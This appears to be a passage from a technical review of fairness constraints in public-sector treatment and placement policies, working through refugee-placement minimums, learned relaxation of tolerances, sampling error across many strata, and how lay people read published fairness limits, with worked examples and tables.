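- **Random.** The group must do at least as well as it would if the agency assigned people to places at random.
- **Proportionally optimised.** The group receives a share of every location's places equal to its share of the refugees. The minimum is the best average it could reach by distributing those places among its own members.
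- **MaxMin.** All groups have the same minimum, which is the highest level that every group can reach at once.

Their opening example shows how the rules differ. Groups P and Q have 50 members each, and there are two locations with 50 places each. Members of P have a 90% chance of finding work in the first location and 70% in the second. Members of Q have chances of 20% and 10%. Being placed in the first location instead of the second therefore raises the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points for members of P but only 10 for members of Q, so an algorithm that maximises employment gives P all the places there. The table adds the results of each rule for this example.

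| Rule | Minimum for P | Minimum for Q | Actual rates (P, Q) | Overall employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90%, 10% | 50% |
| Random | 80% | 15% | 80%, 15% | 47.5% |
| Proportionally optimised | 80% | 15% | 80%, 15% | 47.5% |
| MaxMin | 20% | 20% | 70%, 20% | 45% |

The first two rules give the same minimums here because the members of each group are all alike and so gain nothing by exchanging places. When members differ, the proportionally optimised minimum is usually higher and never lower.

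To meet the minimums, Freund and colleagues attach a price to each location and an amplifier to each group. The price is the multiplier of the location's capacity and the amplifier comes from the multiplier of the group's minimum. Each person goes to the location with the highest value of

(1 + group's amplifier) × chance of employment − price of the location.

Suppose the first location has a price of 0.15 and the second a price of zero. Without an amplifier, a member of Q scores 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 in the first location and 0.10 in the second, so they go to the second. With an amplifier of 1, the scores become 0.25 and 0.20, and the same person goes to the first. A group that would meet its minimum anyway has an amplifier of zero.

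The researchers tested this on 2016 data for 1,175 refugees in the United States, grouped by country of origin, and 1,543 asylum seekers in the Netherlands, grouped by age or by education. They drew 50 random sequences of arrivals from each dataset. The table shows employment as a share of the highest level possible if all arrivals were known in advance and no fairness rule applied.

| Rule | Netherlands, by age | Netherlands, by education | United States, by country of origin |
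|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Random | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Proportionally optimised | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| MaxMin | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The minimums therefore lowered employment by at most two percentage points. Freund and colleagues suggest two reasons why the loss was this small. Some groups exceed their minimums even when the algorithm ignores fairness. In other cases, two people from different groups gain almost equally from the same location, so exchanging their places changes the groups' averages but hardly affects the total.

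To measure fairness, Freund and colleagues divided each group's average by its minimum and used the worst-off group's ratio as the score for each sequence. Methods that ignored fairness averaged below 0.5 in several tests. With amplifiers, the lowest average score in the Dutch tests was 0.91.

Small groups were harder to protect. The American data had 26 groups, the largest with 331 members and the smallest with one. An amplifier works on average over many arrivals, so it can't guarantee much to a group with few members. Freund and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm that reserves some places in every location. If a group seems likely to miss its minimum, its members go to their best location regardless of the price. This raised the lowest average score in the American data to 0.92 and reduced employment by at most one more percentage point.

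Minimums based on current prospects also preserve inequality. In the example, the first two rules require 80% employment for P and only 15% for Q. In the Dutch data, the minimums under these rules fell with age, because older people had lower chances everywhere. MaxMin does more for the group with the worst prospects, but it can require giving that group far more than its share of the best places.

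Like Viviano and Bradic's rule, the approach changes nothing in the running example, because the groups don't compete for places. Suppose each language group in stratum A had to do at least as well as it would if half its members received the service at random. The minimum would be 0.8 points per person for English speakers and −0.8 for Spanish speakers, who on average lose from the service. The unconstrained policy already gives these groups 1.96 and 0.36. It easily meets all four minimums in the two strata, so the gaps stay at 0.40 and 0.20.

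### Loosening the limits that give up the most reward

Resilient constrained learning, the method of Hounie and colleagues described earlier, weighs the reward gained by loosening each limit against a penalty. The agency sets the penalty and a starting tolerance, which can be the same everywhere. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy using the current multipliers, which charge it for the gap in each stratum.
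2. Compare each multiplier with the marginal penalty, meaning the extra penalty for loosening that tolerance slightly further. If the multiplier is larger, loosen the tolerance. If it is smaller, tighten the tolerance, but never below its starting value.
3. Compare each gap with its current tolerance. If the gap is too wide, raise the multiplier. If there is room to spare, lower it, but never below zero.

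The process settles when the multiplier of every loosened limit equals its marginal penalty. Hounie and colleagues prove that such a balance exists if each further loosening gains no more reward than the last. This balance is unique if the marginal penalty always rises.

Suppose the agency in the running example starts from exact parity and sets a penalty of u² for loosening a tolerance by u. In A, the gap without a limit is 0.40, so a tolerance of u requires narrowing it by 0.40 − u. The loss of reward and the penalty add up to

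(0.40 − u)² + u².

This sum is smallest at u = 0.20, where the multiplier, 2 × (0.40 − 0.20), and the marginal penalty, 2 × 0.20, are both 0.4. In B, the same calculation gives a tolerance of 0.10 and a multiplier of 0.2.

The algorithm finds each subgroup's tolerance and multiplier by adjusting both repeatedly. For example, when the multiplier in subgroup A is 0.2, the gap is 0.30. If the tolerance is 0.05, its marginal penalty is 0.1, which is less than the multiplier, so the algorithm loosens the tolerance. The gap is still wider than the tolerance, so the algorithm also raises the multiplier. These adjustments continue until the tolerance reaches 0.20 and the multiplier reaches 0.4.

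With this penalty, the agency halves every gap. A penalty of k·u² would leave each stratum with 1/(1 + k) of its original gap, so A's gap would be twice as wide as B's for any k. The result lies between a uniform tolerance and equal multipliers. At an average gap of 0.15, the agency loses 0.025 points per person, compared with 0.0325 under the uniform tolerance and 0.0225 under equal multipliers.

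*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) gives a general formula for quadratic penalties. If the penalty is (β/2)u², each limit loosens by its multiplier divided by β. The paper uses it for a different purpose, in a neural network where each layer must reduce the error left by the previous layer.

#### Leaving most limits alone

A quadratic penalty loosens every binding limit at least slightly, because the penalty for a very small loosening is negligible. An agency may prefer to keep its published tolerance in most strata and make exceptions only where the limit greatly reduces reward. The multiplier cap from *Everywhere Learning* (June 2026) does this. It is equivalent to a penalty proportional to the amount of loosening, with the cap as the penalty per unit.

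The table compares the two kinds of penalty from two starting points.

| Starting tolerance | Penalty for loosening by u | Final tolerances (A, B) | Multipliers (A, B) | Average gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u² | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.0250 |
| 0 | 0.3u | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.15 | u² | 0.275, 0.175 | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.0081 |
| 0.15 | 0.3u | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.0125 |

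Only the last row keeps the starting tolerance in B. The lower losses in the bottom two rows come mainly from allowing wider gaps, so they are not evidence that starting from 0.15 is better. The quadratic penalty does not keep the starting tolerance in either stratum, which matters to an agency that has committed to that tolerance.

*Everywhere Learning*, which applies a separate limit to every data point, also explains how the choice of cap affects estimation. A large multiplier marks a point that strongly affects the result but is unlikely to appear in a sample, and a lower cap reduces the error that such points can cause. But a lower cap also reduces the penalty for loosening the limits, so the final model may violate the original limits by more. In one example, a curve fitted to noisy data had to pass close to every point. Capping the multipliers loosened this requirement at a small fraction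 of the points and produced a smoother curve that predicted new data better.

#### Where learned limits help

Learned relaxation is most useful when no policy can meet all the starting limits. An ordinary constrained method then has no solution, while a resilient one finds which limits are worth loosening. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits a model's error at each step of a forecast, and uses learned relaxation because nobody knows beforehand which combination of limits a model can satisfy. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the idea to systems that learn a sequence of decisions.

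Hounie and colleagues tested their method on image classification and on federated learning with clients whose data differed. They report that it loosened the difficult requirements most and made the results less sensitive to the starting limits. These tests support the method as a way of training models, but they don't show whether people would accept the resulting tolerances in a public programme.

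The method loosens limits because they are difficult to meet. A stratum may have a large multiplier because treatment helps one language group much more than the other, or because a biased physician recorded worse outcomes for the minority, which makes the apparent difference in benefit larger. The method allows a wider gap in both cases.

The tolerances also change with the data. Suppose treatment effects in A were spread over 16 points instead of 8, while the gap without a limit stayed at 0.40. Narrowing the gap would then reduce reward by twice as much, and with the same u² penalty the tolerance in A would rise from 0.20 to about 0.27. To keep control of its limits, the agency could set a maximum for each tolerance in advance and require a public decision before any learned value goes above it.

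## What more subgroups do to estimation

In the running example so far, the agency knows each gap exactly. In practice, it estimates each gap from a sample, and every extra subgroup reduces the number of people used for each estimate. Estimation errors make a tolerance harder to enforce and can make separate tolerances look useful when they are not.

### How precision falls

Suppose the agency has data on n people in K strata of equal size, with two equal groups in each. Each group in a stratum then has n/2K members. If the policy treats a share p of a group with m members, the sampling variance of that share is p(1 − p)/m, which is about 1/(4m) when p is near one half. With m = n/2K, this equals K/2n. The gap is the difference between two such shares, so their variances add up:

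variance of a gap = K/2n + K/2n = K/n

standard error of a gap = √(K/n).

The table applies this to the 7,135 people in the Oregon data.

| Strata | People per group in each stratum | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,568 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 1,189 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 119 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.118 |

About one estimate in 20 misses the truth by more than two standard errors. For two standard errors to be no larger than the difference between a gap of 0.05 and a gap of 0.10, the agency needs a standard error of at most 0.025. Its sample is large enough to achieve this with four strata, but with 100 strata it would need 160,000 people.

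Unequal group sizes make the estimates less precise, because the smaller group's share is more uncertain. If 8% of the people in each stratum belong to the language minority, roughly the proportion in Oregon, the standard error is about 1.8 times as large as with equal groups. Even with only two strata, the estimates are then too imprecise to distinguish 0.05 from 0.10.

More strata also increase the chance of a false alarm. If 100 strata all have gaps exactly at their tolerance, about two of the measured gaps will exceed it by more than two standard errors. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the agency has to ignore every excess below about 3.3 standard errors, which is 0.39 here. With a tolerance of 0.15, it could act only on measured gaps above 0.54.

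However, more data may be easy to find. The gap depends only on people's characteristics and the policy, so the agency can measure it using records that contain neither past treatment nor outcomes. If Oregon had recorded the same characteristics for all 89,824 people who signed up for the lottery, the standard error with 100 equal strata would be 0.033. The extra records would improve the measurement of the gaps but not the treatment effect estimates, which still require outcomes.

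### Noise that looks like a saving

In the running example, separate tolerances save an amount of reward equal to the variance of the unconstrained gaps across strata. Sampling errors scatter the estimated gaps further, so that

variance of estimated gaps ≈ variance of true gaps + K/n.

Suppose the true gap is 0.30 in every stratum, so separate tolerances save nothing. With 7,135 people in 71 strata, K/n is 0.01. The agency would calculate a saving of 0.01 from noise alone, as large as the real saving from treating A and B separately.

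If the agency acts on this figure, it loses reward. To reach an average gap of 0.15, it subtracts 0.15 from each estimated gap. A stratum with an estimate of 0.40 gets a tolerance of 0.25, and one with an estimate of 0.20 gets 0.05. When the agency later applies these tolerances to a large population, where both gaps are 0.30, it narrows the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.25. The average loss is 0.0325, compared with 0.0225 under a uniform tolerance of 0.15. The group-specific tolerances therefore lose 0.01 more than the uniform one, although they had appeared to save 0.01.

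A uniform tolerance has the same problem if the agency enforces it on the sample gaps. It would narrow the first gap by 0.25 and the second by 0.05, and again lose 0.0325. With a single multiplier, the agency avoids both mistakes and has to estimate only the average gap, whose standard error is √(1/n), or 0.012, however many strata there are. A multiplier of 0.3 would leave every gap in this example at 0.15. So the equal-multiplier rule is easier to estimate than a uniform tolerance, as long as the agency doesn't convert the multiplier into a published list of tolerances. But it gives no assurance about any particular stratum.

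The agency can also subtract K/n from the variance of the estimates to check whether its strata differ at all. If 71 strata have identical gaps, the variance of the estimates will usually be between about 0.007 and 0.013. If the true variance of the gaps is 0.01, it will be near 0.02. The agency can therefore tell that its strata differ long before it knows which ones have the wide gaps.

### Bounds that depend on the smallest stratum

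Cui and colleagues prove upper bounds on the lost reward and on how far a stratum's gap exceeds ε. Both bounds contain terms proportional to 1/√N₁, where N₁ is the number of people in the smallest stratum. In the second bound, these terms are also divided by h, which sets how much the method smooths the cutoff during its search. With a smaller h, the smoothed cutoff follows the true one more closely, but the search is more sensitive to individual people.

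The remaining error terms depend on how many people in the whole sample received the treatment and how many did not, because the neural networks learn treatment effects from all strata together. Each multiplier, by contrast, comes from a single stratum.

The bounds are loose, partly because N₁ appears in the bound for every stratum. Adding one tiny stratum therefore weakens the guarantee for the large ones, even though their gaps are no harder to measure. The guarantee on the gap also covers only one stratum at a time. Covering K strata at once with the same confidence usually means dividing the permitted chance of failure by K, which multiplies one of the error terms by √K.

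The number of characteristics matters even more. For a fixed number of equal strata, and under some further assumptions, Cui and colleagues show that the excess gap shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−β / (3(d + 2β))),

where d is the number of inputs to the neural networks and β describes how smoothly outcomes vary with them. The 24 characteristics in the Oregon study, plus group and stratum, make d = 26. If β is 2, which roughly means that slopes change gradually, the exponent is −1/45. Halving the bound would then take about 35 trillion times as many people. The bound covers the worst case, so it says little about the accuracy that an agency can expect.

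The simulations are more encouraging. At zero tolerance, with 2,000 people in the training data, the average measured gap was 0.034 and 0.033 under the pooled rule and 0.042 and 0.049 under the within-stratum rule. Much of the measured gap may come from the measurement itself, because Cui and colleagues report absolute values. A policy with a true gap of zero would still have a positive measured gap, on average about 0.8 standard errors. With 1,000 people in the test data, equally sized groups and treatment rates near one half, noise alone would produce a measured gap of about 0.025 for one stratum and 0.036 for two.

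In the Oregon study, the gaps varied much more. The table shows the averages over five test sets, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Tolerance | Average gap across income bands | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 (0.086) | 0.017 (0.025) |
| 0.15 | 0.148 (0.138) | 0.162 (0.069) |
| 0.30 | 0.288 (0.257) | 0.271 (0.080) |

At zero tolerance, each standard deviation is larger than its average, so the five results must be very uneven. For example, a gap of 0.22 in one test set and 0.03 in each of the other four would produce the figures for the income bands.

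The first column has a wider spread than the pooled gap, with a standard deviation more than three times as large at a tolerance of 0.30. Dividing people into three bands does not explain this by itself, because averaging over the bands should cancel most of the added error in each band's gap. A likely reason is that some bands contain very few non-English speakers. A test set holds about 1,427 people. If 8% of them do not use English, that leaves about 114, or 38 per band if they are evenly spread, and one person then changes a band's share by 2.6 percentage points. A small band also counts as much in the average as a large one. The policies also differ between test sets, because each was trained on different data.

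Three bands were enough to make the gap unpredictable. The average gap stayed close to the tolerance, but an agency deploys only one policy, and that policy's gap could be far from the average.

### Gaps in outcomes are harder to estimate

When a limit applies to outcomes, the agency has to estimate how people would fare under a policy that many of them did not experience. Suppose the outcome is binary, such as finding a job, with rates near one half. If past decisions gave everyone an even chance of treatment, only half of each group received what the new policy would assign. A method that evaluates the policy only on them has half as much data, so the standard error of a gap in outcomes is √(2K/n). In three equal strata of the Oregon data, it would be 0.029 instead of 0.021. If only a quarter of people had received what the policy assigns, it would be 0.041.

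An agency that can only encourage people to act must also consider how they respond. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou (2023) studied text messages that reminded people in San Francisco about an interview they had to complete to keep their food assistance. The agency can calculate the gap in reminders between groups from people's characteristics. To calculate the gap in completed interviews, it must also estimate how strongly each kind of person responds to a reminder. For the gap in benefits, it must also estimate how much each kind of person gains from the interview. Zhou found that among the people a reward-maximising policy would remind, white and nonwhite clients gained about equally from the interview, but white clients responded more to the message. An agency that measured only the final outcomes could not have told whether a gap came from different responses to the message or different gains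 from the interview.

Outcome limits can also defeat the search for a multiplier. Cui and colleagues suggest extending their method to a rule that gives both groups the same average gain from the policy. In their formula, the multiplier λ no longer shifts the cutoff. It multiplies the treatment effect, so the rule in the running example treats an English speaker if

τ(x) · (1 − 2λ) > 0.

When λ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the policy is the same as without a limit. Once λ passes 0.5, every decision about English speakers reverses, and the policy treats exactly those whom the service harms. In stratum A, the difference in average gain jumps from 1.60 points in favour of English speakers to 0.72 points in favour of Spanish speakers, so bisection would never find a λ that makes it zero. To make it zero, the agency would have to set λ to exactly 0.5 and choose among English speakers by some other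 rule that lowers their gain, since the Spanish speakers already have the highest gain they can get.

### How many observations a guarantee takes

Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026), in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*, calculate the smallest amount of data that any method needs to choose one policy for everybody from several candidates. The chosen policy should have the best average outcome among those that reach a minimum average in every subgroup. The decision maker tests the candidates on one person at a time and can choose which policy to try and in which subgroup.

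To be confident of the choice, a method has to rule out every set of averages under which a different policy would be right. The alternatives closest to the truth take the most observations to rule out. For example, suppose the best policy has a success rate p in one subgroup, which exceeds the minimum by a small margin m. If the rate were just below the minimum, the policy would be unacceptable. To choose correctly with a probability of 95%, any method needs on average at least about

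2.65 × 2p(1 − p) / m²

observations of that policy in that subgroup. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement. Each subgroup has a requirement of its own, so with similar margins the total grows in proportion to the number of subgroups. A method that accepts only a 1% chance of error needs about 1.7 times as many observations as one that accepts 5%.

Zhu and colleagues applied their method to the International Stroke Trial, which compared treatments to prevent blood clots in 19,435 stroke patients. An outcome counted as safe if the patient was alive after 14 days without another stroke or major bleeding. The policy had to give a safe outcome to at least five sixths (83.3%) of the patients in each age group.

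| Treatment | Safe outcome, under 80 | Safe outcome, 80 or older | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin only | 89.3% | 84.3% | 87.9% |
| Heparin only | 87.5% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| Both | 87.1% | 78.4% | 84.6% |
| Neither | 90.1% | 82.5% | 88.0% |

Giving neither drug has the best overall result, but it falls short among older patients. Only aspirin meets both minimums.

Zhu and colleagues then treated the trial's rates as the truth and simulated new trials by drawing patients from the records. After 6,000 patients, their method chose aspirin in 73.7% of the simulations. A method that assigned patients to treatments based on overall results alone chose it in 66.6%, and equal allocation in 63.4%. Directing observations to the doubtful subgroup therefore helps. With 3,750 patients, their method was about as accurate as the method based on overall results was with 6,000. But even with 6,000 patients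 and only two subgroups, their method made the wrong choice in about a quarter of the simulations.

Aspirin exceeds the minimum among older patients by slightly less than one percentage point, so by the formula, a 95% guarantee needs about 7,900 older patients on aspirin alone. The real trial had about 5,500 older patients, and its design implies that a quarter of them, about 1,370, received aspirin alone. The standard error of their success rate is about one percentage point, as large as the margin. The result for giving neither drug is also less than one standard error below the minimum. The trial therefore does not show which of the two treatments meets the requirement in the wider population.

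A method can rule out a policy without determining whether it meets the fairness minimums, if the policy is clearly worse on average than another acceptable one. Zhu and colleagues' method does this. In simulations with 100 policies and three subgroups, it chose correctly 96.3% of the time after 12,000 observations, compared with 39.0% for the method that ignored subgroups when allocating observations.

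Replacing the minimums with a penalty for falling short never reduced the number of observations needed. In one test with ten policies, choosing a policy under the fixed minimums took 853 observations on average. A penalty coefficient of 10 led to the same choice after 1,080, and a coefficient of 5 after 3,179. At a coefficient of 3, the best acceptable policy and a better-performing but unfair one would have scored exactly the same, so no amount of data could have separated them.

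### Loosening or tightening a limit to allow for error

An agency that estimates its gaps can allow for error by loosening the limit, so that noise alone rarely makes the policy break it, or by tightening the limit, so that the true gap rarely exceeds the tolerance.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) take the first approach in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They train a classifier under several fairness limits and add an allowance to each limit. The allowance shrinks as the number of people used in the estimate grows, at best in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Small groups therefore get looser limits, even if the agency starts from a uniform tolerance.

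Metevier and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, take the second. Their algorithm, RobinHood, looks for a policy with a high reward and then tests on separate data whether the policy is fair with high probability. If it fails, RobinHood returns no policy. To make failure less likely, RobinHood penalises candidates during the search, based on the highest level of unfairness that is plausible given the data. Guo and colleagues object that this search is hard to apply to large datasets with many characteristics.

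The table shows the effect of allowances of two standard errors in the running example. The agency starts from a tolerance of 0.15 in both strata, and the loss without an allowance is 0.0325.

| People in the data | Tightened limit | Loss | Loosened limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,135 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.239 | 0.013 |

With 1,000 people, the loss differs by a factor of five depending on whether the limit is loosened or tightened. The loosened limit no longer binds in B and permits a gap of 0.239 in A. Tightening the limit loses twice as much reward as keeping the original, and most of the extra loss comes from requiring certainty.

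With more strata, tightening becomes impossible. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and the agency adopts a policy only if each measured gap plus two standard errors stays below it. With 7,135 people in 18 equal strata, two standard errors slightly exceed 0.10, so even a measured gap of zero fails. If the agency reserves half the data for the test, nine strata are enough to cause the same failure. A method that guarantees fairness in every stratum then cannot return a policy, and the agency must merge strata, raise the tolerance or collect more data.

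Loosening tolerances always produces a policy, but it gives the least protection to the people the agency knows least about. It is still stricter than the size rule of Kearns and colleagues, which makes a tolerance inversely proportional to a subgroup's share of the population. Sampling error is inversely proportional only to the square root of that share. In a sample of 7,135, a subgroup with 1% of the population has about 71 members, and two standard errors of its acceptance rate are about 0.12. The size rule with γ = 0.005 allows it a difference of 0.50, which is more than sampling error can justify.

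### Small groups and shared information

Some methods stop estimating separate values when a group is too small, as FG-FARL does for groups with fewer than 200 records. With 200 independent records, a share near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough for many purposes. Repeated records of the same patients carry less information than independent ones, so the actual standard error is probably larger.

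The common value may suit a small group badly. Suppose stratum A has too few members to get its own multiplier, so the agency gives it the 0.1 calculated for B. The gap in A would then be 0.35, although the tolerance is 0.15, and the agency would have too little data to notice. A fixed minimum size also treats groups of almost the same size differently. If the minimum is 200 records, a group with 199 gets the common value and a group with 200 gets its own.

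Statisticians often use a gradual version, called shrinkage or partial pooling. They move each subgroup's estimate towards the overall average, and they move it further when the estimate is noisier. If V is the variance of the true gaps across strata, the best weight for a stratum's own estimate is

V / (V + K/n),

and the rest of the weight goes to the overall average. The table uses V = 0.01, the value in the running example, and n = 7,135.

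| Strata | Weight on the stratum's own estimate | Typical error without shrinkage | Typical error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.118 | 0.076 |

Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for unusual strata. With 100 strata and an average gap of 0.30, the stratum with the most unequal treatment, whose true gap is 0.50, gets an estimate of about 0.38. If the agency then narrows that gap by 0.23, which seems enough to meet a tolerance of 0.15, the real gap will still be 0.27, above the tolerance.

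Cui and colleagues' method shares information in another way, by training its neural networks on people from all strata. This helps a small stratum if treatment works similarly there and elsewhere. If it works differently there, the networks may not capture the difference, and the policy will then treat the wrong people even if it meets the tolerance.

### Very many overlapping groups

Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as sex and citizenship, can define more than a million overlapping groups, too many for any method to check one by one for every candidate policy. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to avoid checking each group in systems that learn a sequence of decisions. The method maximises total reward while giving every group at least a minimum, which can differ by group.

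Eaton and colleagues adapt the two-player game of Kearns and colleagues so that the second player searches for the group that falls furthest below its minimum reward. The search is a single optimisation problem over all the groups, so it doesn't have to list them. For groups defined by combinations of attributes, they prove that the number of rounds grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of groups. For a million groups, the natural logarithm is about 14.

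This result does not contradict the √(K/n) formula, because Eaton and colleagues measure a group's total reward rather than the average per member. If the group makes up 1% of the population, an error of 0.001 in that total is an error of 0.1 per member. Their algorithm can find the group worst off in total, but the average for a small group remains as uncertain as before.

The algorithm also needs to try out each new policy and observe the results, which an agency with only a fixed file of past decisions can't do. In the experiment, a simulated traveller moved around a network whose nodes belonged to three groups, and the second player observed each new policy for 500 journeys before responding. All three groups reached their minimum within a few rounds, but the experiment did not test the method on the large collections of groups it was designed for.

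The result is a random mixture of policies that meets the limits on average. A single policy drawn from it may leave a group far below its minimum while another policy makes up the shortfall. Eaton and colleagues offer a correction that counts every shortfall but no surpluses, so the policies cannot offset each other.

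## What a list of tolerances tells people, and what it hides

An agency that has set its tolerances still has to explain them to applicants, staff and auditors. Here, a fairness limit is interpretable if people can state it, predict what changing it will do, and check whether the agency met it. Separate tolerances for each stratum are nearly as easy to state as a single tolerance, and the effects of changing them are nearly as easy to predict. But an agency can fit them to existing gaps much more easily than it can fit a single tolerance, which makes checking whether it met them less informative.

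### Stating the limit

A uniform tolerance can be stated in one sentence: "In every income band, the shares of any two language groups may differ by at most 15 percentage points." With separate tolerances and two groups, the agency needs one number per stratum. With more than two groups, it also has to decide what to compare each group with. The table counts the tolerances for K groups in one stratum, so three income bands would triple every count.

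| Comparison | Tolerances for K groups | K = 3 | K = 10 | Largest gap between two groups if every tolerance is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the average | K | 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| With a reference group | K − 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.10 |
| With every other group, in each direction | K × (K − 1) | 6 | 90 | 0.05 |

The shorter lists leave more for the reader to work out. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* uses a reference group, which saves a lot of numbers when attributes combine. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine groups, so the agency needs 8 tolerances instead of 72. Write q₁ for the reference group's rate, qᵢ and qⱼ for the rates of two other groups, and γᵢ and γⱼ for their tolerances. Then

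|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ |qᵢ − q₁| + |q₁ − qⱼ| ≤ γᵢ + γⱼ.

Two groups can therefore differ by as much as the sum of their tolerances, plus a margin for training and estimation error. The paper recommends unequal tolerances to give vulnerable groups stricter protection, but that protection applies only to their differences from the reference group.

Even a uniform tolerance is misleading in this format. The paper defines a model as fair if no two groups differ by more than γ, but limiting each group's difference from a reference group to γ guarantees only that no two groups differ by more than 2γ. Halving every tolerance would restore the guarantee but would exclude some models that meet the definition.

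Limits on each group's distance from the average have a different weakness, because a large group pulls the average towards itself. A group that makes up 90% of a stratum stays within 0.05 of the average even when it leads the remaining 10% by 0.50, so only the small group's tolerance effectively limits the gap between them.

Pairwise limits are the most direct. Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, write them with a slack function s(i, j), which gives the distance by which group i may fall behind group j:

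xᵢ ≥ xⱼ − s(i, j) for all groups i and j.

Here x is whatever the group receives, such as the share treated, and higher values are better. The function can be asymmetric. In their pricing example, young people never pay more than adults, but adults may pay up to $5 more than young people. A symmetric cap of $5 would also let the seller charge young people up to $5 more than adults.

The entries in a pairwise list also interact. Suppose stratum A of the running example has a third language group, Vietnamese speakers, with effects from −4 to 4, and all three groups are the same size. Without a limit, the agency treats 70% of English speakers, 50% of Vietnamese speakers and 30% of Spanish speakers. It publishes three symmetric tolerances:

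- English and Vietnamese speakers: 0.10
- Vietnamese and Spanish speakers: 0.10
- English and Spanish speakers: 0.40

A listed tolerance can be larger than the gap the other tolerances allow. Suppose an agency lets the treatment rate for English speakers exceed the rate for Vietnamese speakers by at most 0.10, and the rate for Vietnamese speakers exceed the rate for Spanish speakers by at most 0.10. English speakers can then lead Spanish speakers by at most 0.20, so a listed tolerance of 0.40 for that pair has no effect. The best policy in this example treats 60% of English speakers, 50% of Vietnamese speakers and 40% of Spanish speakers, but a Spanish speaker who looks up the limit against English speakers finds a number twice as large as the real one. To avoid this, the agency should replace each entry with the smallest total tolerance along any chain of pairs that connects the two groups.

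#### One tolerance for the widest pair

Guo and colleagues avoid the list by applying one tolerance to every pair of groups and correcting only the widest gap at each step. If that gap exceeds the tolerance, their algorithm gives more weight to rewards in the worse-off group and less to rewards in the better-off one. All other groups keep their usual weight.

They tested this on a drug-use dataset with three groups defined by education. The policy had to pick which of four periods each person last used a drug in, and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table shows the average widest gap in reward between any two groups.

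| How the past decisions were made | No limit | Tolerance 0.07 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.102 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| One fixed answer 90% of the time | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| By a policy learned from the data | 0.094 | 0.048 | 0.041 |

Five of the six averages were within the tolerance, but individual runs were less reliable. With random past decisions and a tolerance of 0.05, the standard deviation across runs was 0.027, so many runs probably exceeded the tolerance. The reward rose in three cases and fell in the other three, always by less than the spread between runs.

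The shortcut works only if the tolerance is uniform. With separate tolerances, a gap of 0.12 may be allowed while a gap of 0.08 exceeds its limit, so the algorithm would have to find the gap that exceeds its limit by the most rather than the widest gap.

#### Can lay people set separate limits?

There is some evidence that people without AI expertise can set fairness tolerances. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 of them to assess a credit-rating model. Participants chose which features to protect, picked a fairness measure for each, and set the amount of unfairness they would accept. Their tolerances varied and were stricter than those experts normally use.

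But each participant worked individually with a researcher, using a purpose-built tool. The tolerances also applied to whole features, such as age or gender, rather than to particular subgroups. Setting a few limits with help is easier than making sense of fifty that an agency has published.

### Predicting what a change will do

When an agency loosens a tolerance, an applicant would expect decisions to move steadily from those under exact parity to those without a limit. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (Nachum and Jiang, 2019) calls this property slack-consistency, which allows each person's prediction to move in only one direction as the tolerance loosens. Someone who gets a "no" under exact parity and a "yes" without a limit should switch only once.

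Common methods fail this test. In Nachum and Jiang's simplest counterexample, a model gives everyone in two equally large groups a score between 0 and 1, and scores spread evenly within each group. A classifier predicts "yes" above a threshold, which can differ by group. The scores are a poor guide to the truth:

- In group 1, 60% of people who score below 0.5 are true yeses. Nobody between 0.5 and 0.75 is, and everybody above 0.75 is.
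- In group 2, the true yeses are exactly the people who score between 0.25 and 0.75.

The table gives the most accurate thresholds at three tolerances, calculated from these figures.

| Tolerance | Thresholds (group 1, group 2) | Share predicted "yes" (group 1, group 2) | Person in group 1 with a score of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 75%, 75% | No |
| 0.10 | 0.15, 0.25 | 85%, 75% | Yes |
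| 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | 25%, 75% | No |

A small tolerance lowers the threshold in group 1, because low scorers there are more often yeses than noes. A larger tolerance lets the threshold rise above the band of certain noes, to 0.75. The person with a score of 0.20 therefore gains when the tolerance is first loosened and loses when it is loosened further, and the group that was ahead falls behind.

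Nachum and Jiang found similar reversals in simple linear models trained on three standard datasets, about income, crime and reoffending. In most cases, even a group's average prediction changed direction as the tolerance loosened.

They prove that the problem disappears if the score equals the actual probability of a "yes" among people with the same characteristics and the same group, and if the classifier can use a lottery at the threshold. In practice, they would divide each group into clusters of similar people and use the share of yeses in each cluster as the score. They concede that lotteries look capricious, that applicants can exploit them by reapplying until they win, and that the decision maker often doesn't know which group a person belongs to.

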